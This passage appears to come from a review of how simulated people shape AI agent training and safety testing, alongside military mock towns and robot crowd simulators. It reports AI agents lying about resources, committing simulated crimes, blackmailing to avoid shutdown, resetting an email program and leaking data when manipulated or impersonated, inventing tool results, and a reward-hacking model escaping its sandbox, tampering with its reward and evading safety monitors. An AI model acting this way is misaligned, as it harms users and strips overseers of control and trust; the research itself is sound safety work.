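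Shrinking a population can also change how it behaves. Li and Tao cite social simulations with 500 and 1,000 people, and one with a pool of more than a million voters. They say researchers have no principled way to tell when a smaller version is adequate. Suppose one employee in 200 forwards every rumour to the whole company. A random sample of 25 employees has an 88 per cent chance of containing no such person (0.995²⁵ ≈ 0.88), so most small simulations would show rumours dying out. Adding more ordinary employees wouldn't help much, but deliberately including one who forwards every rumour would.

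### A public society with human users

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a different kind of evidence in *AIvilization v0*. They opened a simulated society to the public in late August 2025, and it grew to tens of thousands of agents. The agents needed food and sleep, studied, applied for jobs, made goods and traded. Human users created agents, gave them long-term goals or immediate commands, and chatted with them. The agents acted on their own between these messages.

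Fan and colleagues compare the society with patterns economists have found in real markets, which is a firmer standard than plausible conversation. In real markets, extreme price changes are more common than a bell curve would predict, large changes tend to follow other large changes, and heavy trading accompanies large price movements. All 23 commodities they analysed showed these three patterns.

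However, the market's design may explain part of the match. Agents trade with a program that sets prices by keeping the product of its stock of a good and its reserve of money constant. If it holds 100 fish and 1,000 coins, a fish costs about 10 coins. Someone who buys 10 fish leaves 90, so the reserve must rise to 100,000/90, or about 1,111 coins, and the buyer pays about 11.1 coins per fish. Because prices move only when somebody trades, some link between trading and price movements would appear even if the agents traded at random.

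Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the link between education and wealth in their simulated society. Wealth rose with education among 11,856 employed characters, with a rank correlation of 0.648, but the society's rules reserve better jobs for educated characters. The researchers say that only the way individual characters sorted themselves into the ranks emerged from the simulation.

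Agents' written self-descriptions, which cover topics such as beliefs, habits and mood, changed slightly more when humans had sent the agents messages. Fan and colleagues measured the distance between successive versions of each description, with 0 meaning that both use the same wording in the same proportions. The average distance was about 0.76. It was 0.003 greater (about 0.4 per cent of the average) when the agent had received at least one human message between versions, and 0.0084 greater (about 1.1 per cent) when it had received eight or more. Users chose when to write, so the messages may not have caused these differences.

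A stronger study would have run the same society without human users, or had people play the agents' parts under the same rules. AIvilization still shows that a society of this size can persist among human users for months. Counting conversations would understate how densely its agents interact, since an agent that buys up the fish raises the price for others it never speaks to.

### Ten agents in a town

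Emergence AI studied much smaller societies in which the agents could harm one another. The company's own account, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents living there for up to 15 days. The agents needed energy to survive and had more than 120 tools for moving, talking, trading and voting. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the tools made all of them possible.

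Four towns each ran on a single language model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. A fifth town had two Claude agents, three Grok, three Gemini and two GPT-5-mini. All ten agents survived in each of the Claude and Gemini towns, three survived in the mixed town, and none survived in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports 683 crimes among the ten Gemini agents, while the Claude town had none.

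Live Science also reports that previously peaceful models became coercive or intimidating. According to the company's figures, one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town, where they lived among other models, committed two thefts and, judging by the breakdown of offences, threw one punch. The other committed no crimes. Together they took 8,168 actions. The crime count covers only punches, thefts and arson, so it doesn't include intimidation, for which the agents had a separate tool.

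| Model | Crimes as a share of actions, town with one model | Crimes as a share of actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.04% |

Three crimes are very few, but the difference from the Claude town, which had none, may not be due to chance. If the Claude town's ten agents were as active per head as those in the town with three crimes, they took about 41,000 actions, and the same crime rate would have produced about 15 crimes. However, a single agent committed all three crimes, possibly in one quarrel. The published figures also come from one representative run of each town, although Akkil and colleagues repeated the runs and say that each town's results were broadly similar.

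The Grok agents' crime rate changed more, and in the opposite direction, falling by about 90% when they lived alongside other models' agents. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more law-abiding neighbours restrained them. They call such changes "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. But the all-Grok town died out within four days, so its crime rate covers only a short, desperate period, and scarcity may explain more of the difference than the neighbours' example does.

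Claude agents often told others that they had no credits left and would soon shut down, when the records showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such lies in the Claude town, more than in any other town. They confirmed 12 deceptions of all kinds in the mixed town, none of them by a Claude agent. At the Claude town's rate, the two Claude agents there would have told three or four lies. Compared with those in the Claude town, Claude agents in the mixed town committed slightly more crime but fewer confirmed deceptions.

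The experiment could therefore show that the make-up of a population affects how a model behaves, which an evaluation of one model on its own would miss. It can't show the effect of the number of agents, because every town started with ten, or the effect of density, because the agents decided where to go and whom to meet. The company could study the effect of number by putting 25 Claude agents in a proportionally larger town. It could study density by putting the same ten Claude agents in a town with 10 buildings instead of more than 40, so that they met more often.

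The deaths in the mixed town cannot replace such an experiment. Crime rose quickly there and then levelled off, and Akkil and colleagues suggest either that it had reached a natural limit or that the population had begun to restrain itself. A simpler possibility is that fewer offenders remained. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes, and one of them, Mira, was later switched off after lobbying for it.

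No group of people lived under Emergence World's rules, so nobody knows how many crimes humans would have committed there. Belinda Chiera, who works on industrial AI at Adelaide University, told Live Science that she sees it as a way to explore what might happen, not as a forecast. Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models instead of each company's best, and they don't present the results as a ranking.

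### Agents at work among real people

The most informative comparison would give one agent the same job in simulation and among real people. Two projects from 2025 come fairly close. Vending-Bench, by the company Andon Labs, gives an agent a simulated vending-machine business in which a formula determines how much customers buy. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Staff could message the model, and they talked it into giving them discounts. Vending-Bench could not have produced this failure because its simulated customers can't ask for discounts. But the two shops also differed in their stock and tools, so comparing them does not establish how much more often an agent fails among real customers.

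*Agents of Chaos* puts agents among a larger group of people but has no simulated version for comparison. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents their own computers, long-term memories and email accounts, and divided them between two chat servers. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, and the twenty researchers could contact it as the owner's colleagues or as strangers. Many of the researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

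In one case, a researcher told an agent called Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret from its owner. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its whole email program. The reset cut off Ash's access to the owner's mail, but the message remained on the email provider's server. This conflict requires both an owner and another person whose wishes Ash tries to respect, so a test with one user could not have included it.

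Other failures depended more on persistence than on the number of people. One researcher complained to Ash about lost emails, rejected its suggestions, accused it of breaching his privacy, and said that time was running out. Ash then sent him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a social security number mentioned in an email, but when asked for the entire email, forwarded it with the number included. One well-played simulated person could reproduce either attack, but many simulators lack a person who keeps trying after a refusal.

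One person's attack can also do more harm in a larger group. After the two weeks, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and told it that a fictional man was planning violence. She asked Ash to warn everybody it knew, and Ash emailed all its contacts. Within minutes, several people wrote to the researcher about the message. If Ash had known only one person, the same mistake would have harmed the man's reputation much less.

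Contact with other agents sometimes made the agents more careful. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira (not the Mira in the simulated town), to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira moved it. When their owner later reminded them to check their email, each posted a summary of its work in a shared channel. Doug saw what Mira had done and warned that the requests looked like an attempt to explore their computers, and the two agreed to be more cautious.

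But two agents can also reassure each other for a bad reason. Another researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claimed to be their owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both rejected the claim at once. When challenged, they asked for confirmation through the chat account and treated the owner's reply as proof. They were right, but an impostor using that account would have given the same answer. Each agent took the other's agreement as further support, but both relied on the same account, so treating them as two independent safeguards would overstate the protection.

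Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, not to estimate how often they occur. They also record attacks that failed. One agent refused to forge a sender's address, and another refused to alter stored emails. Rebuilding the laboratory with simulated researchers could show how many of the same failures appear. The comparison would be fairest if the simulated researchers also had two weeks to learn from failed attempts, since several real researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

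### Changing only the number of people

None of these comparisons changes the number of participants while keeping the task fixed. Cheng and colleagues always simulated five workers, and Akkil and colleagues say they plan to vary population size. AgentViSS has scenes with two to five characters, but the scenes also differ in content. Yang and colleagues came closest when they reran attacks on an agent without the legitimate users, but this tests the effect of having other users present at all, not the effect of group size.

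A direct experiment could give an agent the same scheduling job with 3, 10 or 30 people. The total information and the number of conflicting requests would have to stay the same, or the task would get harder as the group grew. The designers would also have to decide whether the extra people write during the same hour, which raises message density, or over a proportionally longer period, which doesn't. Repeating part of the experiment with human participants would show whether simulated groups change the agent's behaviour as real ones do.

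Such an experiment would need many runs, because harmful behaviour is usually rare. If a larger group raised the rate of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 independent runs at each group size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That many runs would be practical if each simulated a scheduling job that takes a few minutes, but not if each simulated a town for 15 days or required 30 human participants.

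## Documented shortfalls in the simulated training of soldiers, robots and AI agents

Armies train soldiers in mock towns with actors, and engineers teach robots to move through simulated crowds, much as AI developers train agents among simulated people. In all three fields, the training has fallen short of real conditions, sometimes because of the simulated people and sometimes because of the tasks, the scoring or the physics. Each fault needs its own remedy. For example, adding townspeople to a mock town won't help a soldier who has learned there that a thin wall stops bullets.

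### Mock towns for soldiers

In 2002, a US Senate committee asked how many mock towns the armed forces needed for urban training and where they should be. *Preparing for the Proven Inevitable* (2006), by Russell Glenn and six colleagues at the research organisation RAND, proposes a training strategy for 2005 to 2011.

The researchers collected 430 candidate tasks that troops might have to do in a city, drawing on military doctrine, interviews and suggestions from the commands and services. They removed duplicates and tasks that were essentially neither urban nor joint (involving more than one service), then merged the remaining 250 into 34 broad requirements. Some concern fighting, such as not firing on one's own side. Many involve dealing with civilians, such as governing a city, getting intelligence from people, evacuating civilians, and handing power back to a civilian government.

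They then rated 39 types of training resource, from mock towns to classroom courses, against each of the 34 requirements. For each requirement, a resource earned 1 point if it could bring troops to a "crawl" standard, 2 for "walk" and 3 for "run", which meant full readiness for operations. A mock town for a battalion or larger unit scored 84 out of a possible 102, reaching the run standard on 16 requirements and the walk standard on the other 18.

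| Training resource | Score out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Closed military base | 91 |
| Abandoned town in the United States | 90 |
| Mock town for a battalion (several hundred soldiers) or more | 84 |
| Mock town for a company (100 to 200 soldiers) | 55 |
| Mock town for a platoon (a few dozen soldiers) | 44 |
| Civilian role players | 22 |
| Opposing force | 10 |

The low score for civilian role players, who act as residents, reflects the scoring system more than their value, because a resource earned no points for making other resources more realistic. RAND kept several low scorers on its final list because they did this. A developer who valued simulated colleagues only by the tasks an agent could practise with them would underrate them in the same way.

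Most urban training sites were too small. Real urban operations involve hundreds to tens of thousands of buildings, and RAND considered even a 150-building complex inadequate preparation. It recommended about 25 structures at every base that permanently houses a large ground combat unit, plus four sites with about 300 structures each.

A larger town also needs more residents. Exercises rarely had enough civilian actors to represent a real city, where civilians vastly outnumber combatants. RAND is less exact about actors than about buildings. It asks for numbers closer to real conditions and suggests making better use of the available actors, for example by bringing them together at the right moment or using bottlenecks to slow the troops down. This raises density without adding people. Forty actors gathered at one junction can block a patrol that they might hardly affect if they were spread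 across the town.

RAND's rule of thumb for mock towns is "Bigger is better. Bigger and denser is better yet." A pilot who has to find a building with white walls and a red roof can do so easily if the town has only one. Soldiers in a small mock town can see where it ends on either side, so they have less reason to worry about enemies getting behind them.

But a large site may still give few people relevant practice. Some of the biggest sites in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands could host a battalion but train little more than a platoon at a time among the buildings, while the rest sealed off the town or provided covering fire. Counting everyone present therefore exaggerated how many soldiers had trained to fight in a city, just as counting everyone in a simulated company can exaggerate how many people affect an agent's task.

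Exercises also included too few of the interest groups found in a real city, and the civilians in computer simulations had only generic behaviour. Most scenarios focused on combat and neglected restoring order and helping residents.

RAND concluded that nothing on its list could bring troops to the run standard on five of the 34 requirements by 2011. Safety rules and technical limits were the obstacles for one of them, supporting troops with artillery and aircraft. The other four were gathering intelligence from people, shaping conditions in a city, consolidating success, and returning control to civilians. These four involve so many different actions, which interact so densely in a city, that trainers could at best teach people to adapt.

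Other requirements didn't need a bigger town. Headquarters exercises could bring commanders and their staffs to the run standard on 12 of the 34 requirements, at a cost of roughly $3 million to $7 million per exercise. Walking through a real town could do the same for navigation. RAND's evidence therefore supports larger and denser settings for only some kinds of work.

Real opponents also learn. In a chart reproduced by RAND, an officer of the US Army's 4th Infantry Division traces the contest over roadside bombs in Iraq between August 2003 and March 2004. When insurgents built bombs that exploded if somebody cut the wire, the division let only specialists disarm them. The insurgents then set secondary bombs and booby traps for the specialists, and the division switched to robots and gunfire. Neither an actor with a fixed script nor a simulated person who forgets everything after each run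 could reproduce this adaptation.

Some of the worst harm RAND describes was to third parties. In Safwan in 1991 and Al Kut in 2003, vehicles in US convoys ran over and killed Iraqi children who had dashed out to collect food that soldiers threw to them. RAND argues that training should show troops the consequences of such actions, including how a child's death damages relations with the community. These deaths don't prove that more child actors in training would have prevented them.

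RAND's own plans still gave priority to opposing forces. Its illustrative budget for headquarters exercises set aside $27.0 million a year for them and $5.3 million for civilian role players. The numbers of people may not be in the same proportion, since a civilian role player may cost less than a trained opponent.

Soldiers also learned bad habits from faulty physics. In MILES, a training system that US forces used, soldiers fire lasers at one another. The system doesn't distinguish a place that hides a soldier from one that stops a bullet, so a bush can seem as safe as a concrete wall. Trainers also saw soldiers take risks that they wouldn't take under real fire, and called them "MILES heroes". These soldiers' knowledge that the lasers were harmless is a human counterpart of simulation awareness.

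Training rounds that sting make soldiers more careful, but unlike real bullets, they don't go through thin partitions. Soldiers may therefore learn to shelter behind walls that wouldn't protect them in combat. The Australian army once considered building walls of tarpaper or plastic at a training site near Darwin as a cheap remedy.

### What returning troops asked for

For GAO's *Military Training* (2005), auditors working for the US Congress interviewed training staff and troops recently back from Iraq and Afghanistan. The interviewees wanted more civilian role players and more cultural awareness training, to prepare soldiers for dealing with a large civilian population. They also wanted more practice with live ammunition and newly issued equipment. The Department of Defense had already begun to use more role players, improve its mock towns, and add courses on convoys and roadside bombs.

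The troops had experienced both the training and real operations, so their requests are better evidence than a designer's opinion of a mock town. But neither interviews nor RAND's scores, which are expert judgements, can show how much harm additional role players would prevent. A stronger test would compare how similar units behaved in the field after training with few or many role players.

The department also had no agreed standard for how much realism it needed. Joint Forces Command had commissioned a study of training requirements, which was finished in early 2005, but by October the command and the services still couldn't agree on the level or types of joint exercise that troops needed. GAO warned that without specific requirements the department lacked a solid basis for judging suggestions from the field, such as the request for more role players. Developers of simulated offices face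 a similar problem, because no one yet knows how many people are usually around a deployed office agent.

Designers of AI environments plausibly also leave out bystanders and civilian work, as military trainers have, but the military case can't be used to estimate how much this affects an agent. Soldiers have lived among other people all their lives, and an exercise lasts only days or weeks. A model has read a great deal about people, but it can repeat the same environment thousands of times while an algorithm reinforces whatever behavior scores well. Leaving civilians out of a simulation might therefore do more damage to a model's habits than to a soldier's.

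### Robots in simulated crowds

Engineers often train robots that move among pedestrians in simulated crowds. In one common method, the social force model, each pedestrian accelerates as if other people and walls were pushing on them:

dv/dt = (v₀ − v)/τ + Σ (pushes from other people) + Σ (pushes from walls)

Here, v is the pedestrian's velocity, v₀ is their preferred velocity, and τ is the time they take to adjust. Suppose somebody wants to walk at 1.3 metres per second but has slowed to 0.8, and τ is half a second. With nobody nearby, they speed up at (1.3 − 0.8)/0.5 = 1 metre per second squared. The pushes grow stronger as people get closer, so simulated pedestrians steer around one another.

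Another method makes everyone share the work of avoiding a collision. If a robot and a pedestrian are heading straight for each other and need 80 centimetres of sideways distance to pass safely, each moves 40 centimetres in the simulator. The robot can learn to move only its half, and then run into a real person who is looking at a phone and doesn't move aside.

A robot trained in a crowd that ignores it learns the opposite habit, which is to move the full 80 centimetres every time. This is safe on a quiet pavement, but a dense crowd may have no gap wide enough, so the robot stops or takes long detours even though real pedestrians would have made room. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem. A test with one pedestrian at a time might never reveal it, so crowd density matters as well as how each person behaves.

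These distances are invented to explain how a failure can happen, and they don't measure how often robots hurt people. This is the closest of the analogies to an AI agent with a simulated customer, because the shortfall is in the simulated people. An agent that trains with customers who always supply missing details may learn to depend on their help, as the robot depends on pedestrians to do half the avoiding. The analogy is weaker for detecting harm, because a sensor can register a collision but can't register that a customer agreed to something she didn't want.

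Making simulated pedestrians more lifelike does not necessarily train a better robot. Suppose one real pedestrian in 500 fails to make way. A robot would meet about ten such people in 5,000 realistic encounters, but about 1,000 in a cruder simulator where one pedestrian in five fails to make way. The cruder simulator predicts the robot's failure rate on real streets less accurately, but the robot may learn more from it about dangerous encounters. Training and measurement can therefore require different simulated crowds, although a robot trained only among careless pedestrians may become too timid.

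Some gaps between simulation and reality have nothing to do with people. In SimVerity, a simulator counted all 240 light trials as successful, but a camera recorded 42 failures, or 17.5 per cent if each failure was a separate trial. Adding simulated people won't reveal a dead bulb if the simulated lamp always responds to its switch. The camera shows that this shortfall in the physics caused real failures, but not that anyone was harmed. Checks on an AI agent's results can have a similar gap, since a database may show that a shop has issued a refund even if the money never reaches the customer.

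### Faulty scoring in AI training environments

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing a task as intended. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic has tried to remove training environments that encourage this, but by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them.

One warning sign had appeared in February, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It had carried the habit over from other environments that did. It was also adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and resumed from a version of the model that hadn't yet learned these habits.

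The reviewer was a kind of simulated person, but existed only as a mention in some prompts. If notes to the reviewer had helped the model score well, the fault was probably in the scoring rather than in how lifelike the reviewer was. The case still shows that a character in one set of environments can affect a model's behaviour where that character doesn't exist. A model might likewise learn to treat real customers like the simulated ones it trained with.

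In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the software that runs the environments, while the staff responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. The company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, and reinstated each one only after fixing it.

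That share is large enough to affect training constantly. If training had drawn tasks evenly from all the environments, about 96 per cent of 30-task batches would have included at least one task from a flagged environment (1 − 0.9³⁰). The shortfalls were mainly in scoring and tasks, so the share does not measure how many environments had too few people or people who behaved unrealistically.

Anthropic says that human error also kept flawed environments in training for too long, because its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

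To study the effects of such flaws, the company trained a large model on 80 of its environments that models had exploited in real training or that reviewers had found exploitable. It then tested the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises, with another language model writing the result of every tool call. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to the company and to outsiders. In other tests, it interfered with its own reward, tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making biological weapons, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

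The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved much less badly. The training therefore made a large difference, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the flawed scoring from that of additional training of any kind. Training a second model for equally long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate them. Flawed scoring is the likelier cause, because the public models had also been through a great deal of reinforcement learning.

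The trained model behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving. An ordinary conversation with a simulated customer might therefore have missed the problem, no matter how realistic the customer was. Evaluators would have needed a task in which cheating could raise the score.

Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their flaws, so the experiment can't show what happens when only a small share of environments is faulty. It also doesn't separate faults in simulated people from other faults. But an agent can also exploit flaws in simulated people. If it earned a reward for each simulated sale, it could raise its score by pressuring customers as easy to persuade as those in the matchmaking study. A monitor that looks for tampered code wouldn't detect this, because the record would contain only a polite conversation and a sale.

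Nobody has shown that these flaws caused harm in the field. Anthropic hypothesizes that they contributed to the incidents it reported in July 2026, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. One failing in those incidents was the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic later looked for the origin of this tendency and found no single root cause. It found examples of such reasoning in training records, but they didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it.

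The assessment also notes that, before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. Adding simulated colleagues to the existing exercises would not have filled this gap, because the tests lacked this kind of task.

### Safety training that was almost all chat

A sound training environment can also teach too little because it covers the wrong kind of work. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies, acting as agents in fictional firms, sometimes blackmailed an employee to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, the agent reads in the firm's email that Kyle, who is about to wipe the agent, is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail.

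They considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the wrong behaviour. Training in other skills might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might not have covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

The researchers largely favour the third explanation. Almost all the safety training consisted of chats with a user in which the model had no tools, so it had little practice in behaving well while acting on its own. Further reinforcement learning made their test models behave better, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning was causing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a character in a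 story rather than itself.

Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of the chat format by adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to training conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. They left the user's message unchanged, and the tools were no help with the request. Models trained on a mixture that included these conversations improved slightly faster on tests such as the blackmail scenario. Every conversation still had only one user, so any benefit came from the more varied setting rather than from additional people.

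But another set of plain chats worked much better, so the lack of tools can't be the whole explanation. In these chats, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule or avoid oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the model explains what it would do and why. Training on only about 3 million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of a word) cut the misbehaviour rate almost to zero, matching the result from about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests.

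The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered most. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written statement of the model's values. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19 per cent of tests. Skipping an earlier step, in which Claude improved the user's question, raised the rate to only 2 per cent.

Training on examples of good behaviour worked better when the examples included the reasons for it. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI in a situation much like the test did nothing wrong, and the model's misbehaviour rate fell from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the AI in the transcripts also discussed its values and why it was refusing.

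In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's values and stories in which AI characters behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Models can evidently learn something about how to treat people from text alone, without a simulated person replying to them.

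The shortfall Kutasov and colleagues identify was therefore in the range of tasks and the reasons the model learned, not the number of simulated people. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and all the blackmail took place in fictional firms, so the study doesn't show harm in real use. It also doesn't test whether training with several live colleagues would have worked better than advice to one user.

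Training can also make a safety score misleading by fitting a model to the test. Soldiers can similarly get to know a mock town, so RAND recommended changing the layout. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios.

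## Experiments on how realism changes measured safety

An unrealistic test can mismeasure an agent's safety in two ways. First, situations in which the agent would misbehave may never come up, or may come up far more or less often than in deployment. Second, the agent may detect something artificial in those situations and act differently. Reweighting the results to match how often each kind of situation occurs in deployment can correct the first error if the test includes every kind. It can't correct the second, because the failure rates measured for each kind are wrong.

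The two errors can also bias a result in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of an office agent's real jobs give it a reason to lie to a colleague, and that it lies in 10 per cent of those, or 0.2 per cent of all jobs. An evaluator builds a test entirely out of such jobs. The agent recognises half of them as tests and lies in 2 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, so the measured rate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 per cent. This is 30 times the rate across all real jobs, but lower than the 10 per cent rate in real jobs that give the agent a reason to lie.

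A more convincing test would raise the figure towards 10 per cent, and a more typical selection of jobs would lower it towards 0.2 per cent. Because both changes can be called "realism", researchers may report opposite effects of realism even if they agree about the model.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* addresses both errors by reusing conversations that people had with an earlier model. It has five steps:

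1. Draw a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for the models that grade the replies, and count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. This rate is the prediction.
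5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore cover people chatting with an assistant much better than they cover agents in an office.

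For GPT-5.4 they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They changed the test software after the model's release, but fixed the final predictions before looking at the real rates. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
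| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method predicted the tripling of the rate in the first row almost exactly, but its prediction for the last row was too low by a factor of 21.

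Across three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, so a forecast can score well by getting the rough order right. Assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall, and the replay method beat that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories.

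The method is more useful for predicting changes. It beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all three releases, it predicted the direction of changes that large 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual test uses a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before. On the types of forbidden content that both methods could forecast, the method was right about 12 of 13 such changes, compared with 7 for the usual test.

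To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. The model and the users were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference came from the test's software and tools. That difference caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly suspect that the test generated replies with different software from the live service, a fault they have since fixed.

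The difference between one release's conversations and the next one's mattered less. But ChatGPT's users in January presumably resemble its users in March, so this doesn't show that the user population has little effect. A test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, comes closer to measuring that effect. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent conversations. They were still right about which of two models behaved better 63.9 per cent of the time. However, the topics and dates also differed, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the users, and each conversation still had only one user.

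### Nobody answers the new reply

A replayed conversation uses a real user's messages up to the point where the new model replies, and no user responds after that. Suppose a woman asked for help with a difficult message to her sister, the old model drafted one, and she wrote back "Thanks, sent". If the new model suggests phoning the sister instead, the woman's recorded reply no longer makes sense. OpenAI's method discards that reply and grades only the new model's response. The sister appears only in what the user wrote about her.

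This limits the method to harm that shows in a single reply. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also simulated several further turns, but this didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. However, they were forecasting rates of misbehaviour that a grader can find in one reply, and extra turns would help least with that kind. Some conversations are cut just after a user has argued with a refusal, so the new model does face real persistence, although the old model wrote the refusal.

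Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions change files and send messages. The researchers took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex, and had another model simulate the results of the new agent's tool calls. They gave this tool simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent when it had them all. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart.

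That result is impressive for tools, though it is much weaker evidence about people. A program can run a command on the old code and report the true output, but if the new agent sends a colleague a message that the old agent never sent, no record shows how the colleague would have answered.

Replay also misses rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

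### Three measures of awareness

OpenAI's researchers used three measures to compare GPT-5.2's awareness of testing in real conversations, replayed conversations and conventional tests. For the first, a separate copy of the model read a finished conversation and judged whether it was a test. For the second, a monitor looked for statements in the model's reasoning that it was being tested. The third, "metagaming", covers any reasoning about the oversight process.

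| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model identifies a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning says that it is in a test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

All three rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. They were therefore at most about 14, 0.05 and 0.3 per cent, far below the rates for nearly every conventional test.

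Some of the contrast comes from the tasks in the tests. The copy often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was usually trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The comparison shows that replay avoids most of these signs, but it doesn't show how much they change a model's behaviour, because conventional tests also differ from real conversations in their tasks.

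### Real tasks in a simulated workplace

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. The researchers took records of their own institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a language model summarise each session as a task, and reran those tasks in a simulated setting. Since the work was the same, a model that could tell the rerun from the original must have noticed something in the simulation.

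The researchers built the setting on the auditing tool Petri. By default, the model that runs a Petri audit sometimes invents suspiciously convenient tools or implausible results. To avoid this, the researchers inspected the requests that Claude Code sends and copied its tools and its way of managing a conversation.

The imitation worked well. When shown a real session and a rerun, most models did worse than chance at identifying the test. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. On another set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged ordinary Petri more test-like than the other setting in 74 per cent of comparisons.

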